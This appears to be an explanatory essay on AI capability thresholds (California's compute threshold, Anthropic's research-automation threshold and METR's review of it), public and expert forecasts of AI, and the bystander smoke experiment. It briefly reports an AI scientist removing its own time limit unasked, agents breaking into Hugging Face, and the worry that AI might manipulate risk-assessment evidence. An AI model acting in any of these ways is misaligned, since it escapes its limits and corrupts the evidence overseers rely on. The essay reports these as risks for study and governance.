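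Rules that apply to whole companies avoid the problem of sorting models. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that has no compute threshold and covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on one model. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed combining the two approaches by covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. The proposed compute threshold is a tenth of California's. Anthropic said that a capability threshold might make sense later, as dangerous models became cheaper to train.

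Company rules miss small developers with dangerous models, and falling training costs make such developers more likely. California's governor has recommended baseline standards for all AI companies (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These standards, which are not yet law, would close that gap but would also regulate many harmless firms.

### Who could see it

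Lawmakers set these thresholds in advance and defined them more exactly than any of the others discussed so far. Crossing one has legal consequences, but a model that reaches the same ability with fewer operations than the threshold does not trigger them.

Only the developer knows how much compute it used. Anthropic must have known this about its models as it trained them, while the public found out in December. Kaplan said that public estimates of the company's training compute were typically too high. Nesov had put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and now thinks several of them were probably below 10²⁶. An informed outsider had therefore probably placed those models on the wrong side of California's threshold, even though the main attraction of a compute threshold is that it is objective.

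The Commission can change its number itself, but as of April it had not committed to do so. In California, an early draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the final version leaves this to the Legislature, with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. The department must consider how early and how easily a developer can tell whether it is covered, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, but it stopped taking public comments on 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan published his figures.

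## Automation of AI research inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Capable models can now fall below the legal compute thresholds mainly because developers have found better algorithms, and AI systems increasingly help find them. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, based on models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model did not meet it.

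### Why this threshold matters most

Many writers on AI risk care more about the ability to automate AI research than any other, because it affects how soon all the others arrive. An AI that is good at AI research, unlike one that is good at hacking, might make next year's AI better at biology. Anthropic gives this reason in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Suppose a safeguard takes 12 months to build, and the ability it should contain is 16 months away at today's pace. If progress doubles in speed, the ability arrives in 8 months and the safeguard is 4 months late.

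The acceleration could also reinforce itself if better models are better at AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this recursive self-improvement as an exception to their view that AGI is not a milestone. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a scenario from Anthropic in which only computing power limits the pace. Anthropic says it is least certain about whether anyone could solve the alignment problem in that case. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that even this warning understates the risks.

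### The wording of the thresholds

Anthropic considers its threshold met if either of two things is true:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs.
- The pace of AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

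Anthropic uses as its baseline the fastest progress it saw over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to the research. "Double" means two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together are worth a ninefold increase in compute. Doubled progress would therefore be worth an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in one year.

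That standard is demanding because, if compute still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the other factor of 27 (3 × 3 × 3). Researchers would have to make three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one year.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, which the company plans to replace, has two thresholds for self-improvement. A model is High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would have helped each of them in 2024. It is Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. A company whose pace of progress had doubled could therefore meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's Critical threshold.

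Both companies make this decision internally. OpenAI's leaders make it, as they do for hacking. At Anthropic, staff draft the risk assessment, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say.

### What 90% of the code means

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. But Claude's share of the code is a poor measure of its share of research progress. If Claude writes a 900-line testing tool and a researcher writes 100 lines that fix a flaw in the training method, Claude has written 90% of the code, but the researcher may have made most of the progress.

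The volume of code has the same weakness, since it can grow much faster than the models improve. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code per day as two years earlier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The October filing put daily code per engineer in the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, modelled what the eightfold figure implies about research speed. A reply to his post describes engineers who spend half their time writing code and half on other work, such as deciding what to write. If every piece of code needs a fixed amount of that other work, even instant coding could only double their output. Anthropic's engineers far exceeded that, so either the extra code needs less thought per line or AI has sped up the other work too. The first explanation would imply a much smaller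 speedup in research than the second.

Anthropic's other measure is closer to the threshold. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work that Claude led.

Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings. The line between helping and leading is blurry, so a lenient rater would report a higher share than a strict one. But only an extraordinary change in leniency could turn 1% into 26%, so the share almost certainly rose. Possible manipulation is a harder problem. Anthropic warns in its policy that once AI has automated research to this degree, AI systems might be able to manipulate the evidence in risk assessments, and Claude's ratings of how much it is doing are evidence of that kind.

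Even a perfectly accurate rating would measure Claude's share of the work and not the effect of that work. Claude could lead a quarter of Anthropic's projects but contribute much less than a quarter of its progress if people led the most important projects.

### Surveys and an outside check

Before it had these figures, Anthropic relied heavily on a survey of 16 staff about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found this evidence too weak to rule out the danger. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an answer from someone who thought the chance was 45% would have counted as reassuring. Five people at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them individually,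 then reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold, although one had never directly answered the question.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. But it objected that Anthropic was wrong to look for full automation of someone's job, because AI that ran all the experiments while people chose the direction could speed up progress enormously without reaching that point.

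METR then spent 11 weeks, from August to October, examining the pace of research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

The team used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72.

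*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic refers in its policy to "the pace of AI progress", which leaves open whether the company's own pace or the whole industry's should count.

Gregory Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*, that no scale of AI ability has units of constant size. If a point near the top of an index represents a smaller improvement than a point lower down, a model that gains points twice as fast may not be improving twice as fast. The policy's example avoids this problem by measuring progress in equivalent compute, but METR's public estimate uses the index. The two measures agree only if each extra point requires the same proportional increase in compute.

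Despite these doubts, METR's work is the best outside evidence. The public can see only part of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The assessment covered only Anthropic, so it doesn't show how close OpenAI is to its goal of an autonomous AI researcher.

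### Seven possible dates

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the assessment, read it alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Days earlier, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic then changed that statement.

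| Date in 2026 | Statement about the research threshold |
|---|---|
| 10 February | Anthropic says Opus 4.6 does not cross the version then in force, but that this is getting harder to rule out |
| 15 July | METR later finds it plausible that the models of this date had crossed an early-warning threshold |
| 14 August | Anthropic says AI has not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2 |
| Early November | Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
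| 6 November | Cotra says Anthropic appears to have crossed it already |
| 9 November | Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5.2 does not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic says it has met the threshold, judging by its rate of progress and the models it expects |

Zinner points out that the last two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The policy's phrase "observe or expect" lets Anthropic conclude that the threshold has been crossed before the doubling happens. That makes the threshold more useful as a warning, but the date of the crossing then depends partly on when Anthropic changes its forecast.

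According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the private version of the report containing the August statement that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, just under 2. The public version said the number was below 2, which was probably true but gave readers very little information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

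The threshold also changed. In March 2025, Anthropic had two thresholds for AI research, the lower being the ability to fully automate entry-level work. On 10 February 2026, the company said that ruling out the lower threshold took more subjective judgement than it would like. It rewrote the policy two weeks later. The current version has no entry-level threshold, although Anthropic says in it that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds may be sensible.

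In April, Anthropic said that doubling the rate of progress meant doubling how fast AI's abilities improve, not how productive researchers are. The company called this a clarification that didn't significantly change the policy, and the old wording did allow both readings. But the reading it chose is much harder to satisfy. Cotra estimates that researchers would have to work about ten times as fast to double progress in this sense. If the threshold were based on productivity, Anthropic would cross it when its researchers worked twice as fast, presumably much earlier.

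Even a simpler trigger would be hard to date. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that planners reassess their assumptions when AI has substantially automated more than 50% of AI research. If Claude's share of the work kept rising by as many percentage points a month as it did from February to August, it would pass 50% around February 2027. If the odds (the share Claude led divided by the share it didn't) instead kept growing by the same factor each month as in that period, Claude's share would have passed 50% in October 2026. In Todd's extrapolation, which Mowshowitz quotes, Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027.

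### Models that outsiders cannot test

Anthropic revealed on 14 August that it had a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026). A developer can use such a model for research before anyone outside the company knows it exists, so the strongest evidence about automation comes from models that outsiders can't use.

Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz explains that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace had stayed the same, but the internal models make that hard to believe. Even Ryan Greenblatt, who had followed Anthropic's policy closely enough to criticise its security standard, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

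The internal model that OpenAI used for the Navier–Stokes problem is an example from mathematics. Outsiders could examine the proof once OpenAI disclosed it, but they couldn't find out what else the model could do or how long OpenAI had been using it for other work.

Some of METR's methods also don't work for unreleased models. METR could cite months of uneventful public use as evidence that Opus 4.6 was safe, but an internal model has no such record. The policy partly makes up for this by requiring Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed. However, the 30 days start when Anthropic makes that decision, not when the model starts work.

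### Bottlenecks and smooth curves

One objection is that no sharp threshold exists, because human judgement, experiments and computing power still limit the pace of research. AI can suggest a thousand changes to a training method, but someone has to choose which ones to test, and each test uses chips the company could have used for something else.

Cotra agrees about the limits and builds them into her estimate. In her simple model, labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

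rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power)

If computing power stays the same, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Each new improvement also gets harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings her estimate to roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, but this lends her estimate less support than the close match suggests, because METR has found in its own trials that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work.

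So bottlenecks explain why making researchers vastly faster only doubles progress, but they don't show that progress hasn't doubled. They could still prevent the next doubling, which is why Cotra calls it "naive" to extrapolate from her figures to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

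Human judgement may not remain a bottleneck for long either. Anthropic tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The test may overstate Claude's ability, since people are most likely to choose badly at difficult points, but the improvement took only five months.

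Other people worry about the threshold because the share rises gradually. The end of a match or the publication of a proof gives everyone an occasion to ask what to do next, but a rise of four points a month looks too small to prompt the question. A developer could go from 1% to 90% without ever discussing whether it should.

Both sides can be right about the curve. The legal alcohol limit for drivers works, even though nothing special happens at that level, because police can measure it and a known penalty follows. Anthropic similarly chose a threshold of double the normal pace, but it had trouble measuring it and has attached much weaker consequences than it once promised.

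### What outsiders would need to see

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that the leading companies track the automation of their research in a standard format, because outsiders who infer it from indirect signs will be far less reliable. It also expects companies to hold back unless their rivals do the same. Anthropic's concern about helping other developers is reasonable, but several useful facts would reveal little about its methods:

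- the date on which each internal model started doing research, and its score on a common index;
- the share of work that AI leads, with the rating instructions and a sample that people have rated independently;
- the growth in computing power for training and for experiments, so that others can separate its effect from that of AI;
- the private estimate and its range, whenever the public version says only that a number is below a threshold.

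The last of these would have mattered most in August. Where evidence really is too sensitive to publish, Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena METR's full report.

### Who decided, and what followed

Anthropic and OpenAI both described this threshold in advance, although Anthropic reworded its version in the same year it crossed the threshold. Anthropic's staff had the relevant figures first, and METR saw many of them from August. The public learned of the crossing in November from a prospectus for investors. A company can be sued for leaving something important out of a prospectus, which may be why the clearest statement appeared there. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind that statement.

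Crossing the threshold triggers less than it would have under Anthropic's original promise to pause. The current policy requires outside review when a risk report covers a model past the threshold and has significant redactions. It also lists work Anthropic plans to do in any case, such as logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for problems. The strictest measures, including security against the most capable governments, are only recommendations for the whole industry.

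In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. The company's roadmap of 19 October promised a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation. When Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, three weeks after announcing that it had met the threshold, the July version of the policy was still in force.

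## Surveys and forecasts of what AI can do

Anthropic surveyed its staff and the American public in August 2026. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, even though the staff had watched AI take over more and more of their research for months before the public learned how far it had gone. They disagreed about what AI would be able to do by 2030.

The expectation gap is the difference between what AI can do and what people believe it can do or soon will do. Beliefs about AI's future effect on jobs and economic growth are separate, because even a very capable system changes little until people use it.

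### Anthropic's two surveys

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed the adults, who had signed up to an online panel, and weighted their answers to match the adult population. Anthropic polled staff from every department and did not weight their answers.

Both groups answered questions about eight tasks, from everyday emails to a Nobel-level scientific discovery, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the report. They estimated when AI could do each task as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone would use it that way. They also answered questions about their own work.

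| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | 39% yes | 91% yes |
| Will AI be able to do at least 80% of your current work by 2030? | 5% of workers | Over half |
| How much of your working time could AI cover by 2030? | 28% on average, among workers | 75% on average |
| Does AI cut the time for a task to a quarter or less? | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

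The 39% leaves out people who answered "don't know". Between 12% and 21% of the public gave that answer, depending on the question, so probably between 31% and 34% of everyone asked expected a Nobel-level discovery. Staff could not answer "don't know", although they could skip questions. The wording is a little odd, since hardly any skilled professionals ever make a Nobel-level discovery.

The answers about people's own work exaggerate the disagreement about AI. Suppose everyone believes that by 2030 AI will be able to do 80% of desk work and 10% of physical work. People who work only at desks will answer 80%, and people who divide their time equally between the two will answer 45%. Answers to the Nobel question don't depend on the respondent's own work, and the groups were still 52 points apart on it.

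Anthropic sells AI and was preparing to sell shares, so it benefits if investors believe its staff know where AI is heading. People who doubt that AI will become important also seldom take jobs there. But the staff use the newest models all day, including some that nobody outside the company has tried. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents at Anthropic were logging six times as many working hours as its employees. The surveys can't show how much of the staff's answers comes from this experience and how much from hope.

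The surveys also do not show that the public is wrong about 2030, because nobody knows yet. The 52-point difference is a disagreement between two groups, and it is an expectation gap only if one of them turns out to be mistaken.

Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in late September. The share who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%, the largest change in any answer. Between the two polls, OpenAI had released Astra and disclosed its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Two polls can't show whether these events caused the rise, but a five-point increase in about a month doesn't suggest that the public is determined to give AI no credit.

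### Beliefs about today's AI

Two groups can agree about what AI can do and both be wrong. A better way to test present beliefs would be to ask people to guess a result that researchers already have, such as how many FrontierMath Tier 4 problems Astra solved, and compare their guesses with the answer. Anthropic's Public Record is a suitable survey for this. It reached 51,993 Americans in late 2025, including people who don't use AI, and the company plans to repeat it regularly.

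People can also agree about which tasks AI can do and still be wrong about how it behaves. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 41.5% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". This is true in the sense that a person usually starts them, but it poorly describes Sakana's AI scientist, which removed its own time limit without anyone asking it to. Someone who thinks AI only follows instructions may know that it writes good code and still not see why a developer would need to monitor it.

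In the same sample, 25.6% said that these systems can tell true from false, and 22.3% said that they make the right decisions without human supervision. So some people probably trust AI too much while others underestimate how independently it can act, and averaging their views would make public opinion look more accurate than it is.

In Quinnipiac University's March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority of Americans said that AI was developing faster than they had expected.

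### Expected effects on growth and jobs

Sacher and colleagues used Anthropic's model of the economy to calculate the US economic growth rate in 2030 implied by each person's survey answers. The median was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff. The economy would double in about 13 years at the first rate and in a little over 4 years at the second. Respondents didn't forecast these figures themselves, so the figures are reliable only if the model is. Still, 5.4% is roughly twice the usual American growth rate, which suggests that the public expects more than minor change.

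Among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was about equally strong in the two groups. Sacher and colleagues take this to mean that staff and the public share a theory of the labour market but have had different experiences of AI.

Other polls show that many people are worried about AI. In a Quinnipiac University poll, seven in ten people said AI would reduce the number of jobs. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an October survey of over 7,300 adults, who expected AI to help the economy grow but not to create jobs. Their overall sentiment towards AI was 42 on a scale from 0 to 100, where low scores are negative. These people didn't need to believe in AGI to be worried. This complicates step 4 of the argument about unnoticed thresholds, which holds that people take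 serious precautions only once they think real AI has arrived, although worry isn't the same as precaution.

### A panel's forecast of AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Most of those on the panel qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a US intelligence research agency's forecasting tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

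Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, gives results from a survey in April and May. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that does two things:

- It outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job.
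- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

It is easy to misread 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. Since the date assumes that AGI arrives this century, the overall chance by 2050 is nearer 80% × 50%, or 40%. It would reach 50% only in the late 2050s. (Multiplying one median by another is a rough method, but it is close enough here.)

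These dates are compatible with a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, because an AI could make several such discoveries and still fail the institute's definition by being worse than good professionals at one ordinary office job. Using 2025 as the baseline stops the standard from rising as professionals improve. But the panel still has to vote on whether AI meets the standard, and if panellists find new reasons to say that it falls short, as people have often done before, the forecast date will slip even if AI progresses as expected.

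The institute has had trouble with this kind of question. In an earlier survey it described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and made people choose among them. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that nobody could answer "none of these". The institute also mistakenly treated predictions about which scenario the panel would later choose as probabilities of the scenarios. If all the panellists were certain of the same middling outcome but expected 30% of their colleagues to call it rapid, this would be treated as a 30% chance of rapid progress, though none of them believed that. After the criticism, the institute revised its report and the post *Introducing LEAP*.

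Survey forecasts of AI can depend on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a large survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two milestones sound similar, but the second also requires employers to adopt the machines. Asking about the same milestone in different ways shifted the estimates by 10 to 15 years.

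### Milestones that came early

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters predicted, among other things, how well AI would do by mid-2025 on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). They also predicted when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The institute later compared the forecasts with the results and concluded that both groups, especially the superforecasters, had underestimated AI.

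| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The benchmark figures are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than they seem. Each is presumably the probability that forecasters had given to a score at least as high as the real one. Even an excellent forecaster will give that outcome less than 50% about half the time, because nobody knows the score in advance. If the three benchmarks were independent, a good forecaster would do as badly as the experts, with every figure at 43.5% or lower, about 8% of the time (0.435³), and as badly as the superforecasters 0.8% of the time. The benchmarks aren't independent, because one general advance can raise all three scores, so bad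 luck is more plausible than those percentages suggest, though it is a less plausible explanation for the Olympiad forecasts.

A study of biological risk had a similar result. The institute asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters when AI would match a team of leading virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work. Most of the experts said 2030 or later, but AI reached that level in early 2025.

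In the latest example, the institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, when the best AI model had a METR time horizon of 1.5 hours, measured at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. The median forecasts for the best figure by the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

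The AI Security Institute had already reported on Mythos Preview's hacking ability in April. So for at least part of the survey, people were predicting what AI would do by December when a model that could nearly do it already existed. This was an expectation gap about the present, among people who follow AI for a living or predict things unusually well. It came from an out-of-date measurement and didn't require any change in standards.

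Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the expected impact of AI by 2040 rose. On a ten-point scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, the experts' rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's rating barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. Following the same people matters because, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* points out, an average can also change when different people answer. The post also shows that forecasts don't always move in one direction. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, moved their AGI forecasts later during 2025, then earlier again in 2026.

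### Predictions that came true late or not at all

Well-known people in AI have also publicly overestimated how quickly it would progress. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Nine years later, demand for radiologists had grown. Software had become good at reading some kinds of scan, but a radiologist also decides which scans to order, talks to other doctors and answers for mistakes.

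Driverless cars have a longer list of missed dates. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but it didn't. General Motors gave up on its Cruise robotaxis in 2024. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in some American cities, years later than predicted. Driving also shows that people can overestimate AI's abilities as well as how fast others will adopt it. Handling 99% of junctions correctly is not enough for a car to be useful as a taxi, even though solving 99% of problems sets a record for a mathematics model.

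In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. In September 2025, critics correctly called this prediction wrong. A year later, Claude was writing most of the code at Amodei's company. Anyone who had concluded from the missed date that AI would not write most code soon would have been more wrong than Amodei.

Sam Altman misjudged how quickly AI would change society. In an August 2026 podcast, he said he had expected much more disruption soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023, with the software business "up for grabs right away". He said he was wrong about the speed because "the economy just has so much inertia", as Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* reports. People kept buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way.

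Forecasters have tended to predict slower progress than occurred on tests that a computer can mark, and faster replacement of people by machines at work. This pattern is tentative, because people remember the most embarrassing predictions, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that too few forecasts have been resolved to show how reliable the methods are.

### Does the expectation gap make AI more dangerous?

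Lawmakers need years to write and pass rules, so if they underestimate next year's AI, their rules may be out of date when they take effect. Similarly, a company that thinks AI can't break into a well-protected network has no reason to spend money on stopping it, and the Finnish judges who thought a machine couldn't write colloquial Finnish were easy to fool. People who overestimate AI cause a different kind of harm by handing it decisions that it gets wrong.

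Sceptics can answer that acting on forecasts would have been a mistake about as often as ignoring them. For example, radiologists take about a decade to train, so if students in 2016 had taken Hinton's advice, hospitals would be short of radiologists now.

False alarms also make people less likely to believe later warnings. If each one loses a fifth of the audience, only about half remain after three (0.8³ ≈ 51%), and the fourth warning might be correct. Altman complained in the same podcast that people building AI keep talking about a 25% chance of destroying the world, or half of all jobs disappearing within a year. He heads a company facing a backlash, so he has reason to want less of this talk. His complaint is still fair, but only about the jobs prediction, which can be proved wrong within a year. The absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't make the 25% estimate a false alarm, but the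 public may remember it as one.

Slow adoption also gives people time. Altman thinks gradual change makes for a smoother transition, and the Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026) quotes him calling society's inertia "probably a good feature". His argument is convincing about jobs, because if most firms take ten years to reorganise around AI, workers and governments can watch the first few do it and prepare.

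Altman's argument about inertia applies to the average firm, but the most worrying uses of AI don't depend on how quickly such firms adopt it. The argument is much less convincing about hacking, where one criminal group can do great damage without waiting for anyone else to adopt AI. It doesn't help with automated AI research either, because the companies doing that research adopt their own models at once.

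So the type of mistake matters more than whether people are too optimistic or too pessimistic in general:

| Mistake | Example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimating present ability | Forecasters who didn't know how capable Mythos Preview was | Faster testing and publication, and stronger defences now |
| Underestimating future ability | The Olympiad forecasts | Early work on safeguards that take a long time to build |
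| Overestimating present reliability | People who think AI makes the right decisions without supervision | Warnings and human checks |
| Overestimating the speed of social change | Hinton on radiologists, Altman on software | Patience with measures for the job market |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly recommends that governments base safety and security measures on what AI can do and whether that makes existing risks worse, and workforce measures on observed changes in jobs and productivity. On that advice, governments shouldn't relax about hacking because Altman was wrong about the economy, or start retraining workers because of an alarming hacking result.

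The disagreement between Anthropic's staff and the public supports weaker conclusions than any of these. Until 2030, it can show only that people need to prepare for more than one future.

### When nobody has to act on a forecast

Nobody decided in advance how large an expectation gap had to be to call for action. The individual forecasts had clearer thresholds. The tournament questions had fixed wording, and anyone could compare the answers with the results. The institute found its own forecasters' mistakes this way. Its AGI question, however, depends on a vote.

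Developers usually know what a model can do before forecasters do. Anthropic could see what Mythos Preview could do before METR published the model's time horizon, while the panel was working from an older model's time horizon. Outsiders can read the survey questions and results, but they can't check whether the Anthropic employees who didn't respond were more sceptical than those who did.

No safeguard depended on any of these forecasts, which was probably fortunate in biology. Most of the experts had expected AI to pass the virology milestone in 2030 or later, but it did so in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI added protections that same year because of tests on their own models.

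## The smoke experiment and the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in

Good tests and forecasts improve safety only if people act on them. In a 1968 psychology experiment, most people who were alone in a room reported smoke coming through a vent, but most groups stayed where they were. Eliezer Yudkowsky used this result to argue that people won't react to AGI in time, and another writer on AI risk replied that he had misunderstood how people escape from fires. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, so both accounts can now be compared with a real event.

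### The room with the smoke

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latane and Darley (1968) had students fill out a questionnaire, then piped white smoke into the room. Some students were alone, some sat with two actors who pretended not to care, and some sat with two other students who knew no more than they did.

| Who was in the room | How often somebody reported the smoke |
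|---|---|
| One student | 75% |
| One student and two passive actors | 10% |
| Three students | 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

In the other five groups, nobody reported the smoke even when it made them cough.

If three people each independently had a 75% chance of acting, at least one would act in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). On the same assumption of independence, a rate of 38% means each person had only about a 15% chance, so having company made each student roughly five times less likely to act. With only eight groups, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 76%, but even 76% is far below 98%.

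People may stay because they don't want to look frightened. Latane and Darley thought it more likely that people see others looking relaxed and conclude that nothing is wrong. Students who stayed reportedly said they hadn't thought it was smoke. FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, a chapter in an open textbook, adds diffusion of responsibility, where each person does less because somebody else might step in. The explanations call for different remedies. Embarrassed people need to know that leaving is acceptable, people who have misread the situation need better evidence, and people who are waiting for someone else need to be told that acting is their job.

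Yudkowsky had read several replications and variations and called the effect blatant, though he acknowledged that it might still turn out not to replicate, like other findings in psychology. A filmed rerun had the same outcome but was more of a demonstration than a controlled study. Even a perfect replication would only show how strangers act when they have a few minutes to decide, whereas governments and companies have months and can talk to each other.

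### Yudkowsky's argument that no alarm will come

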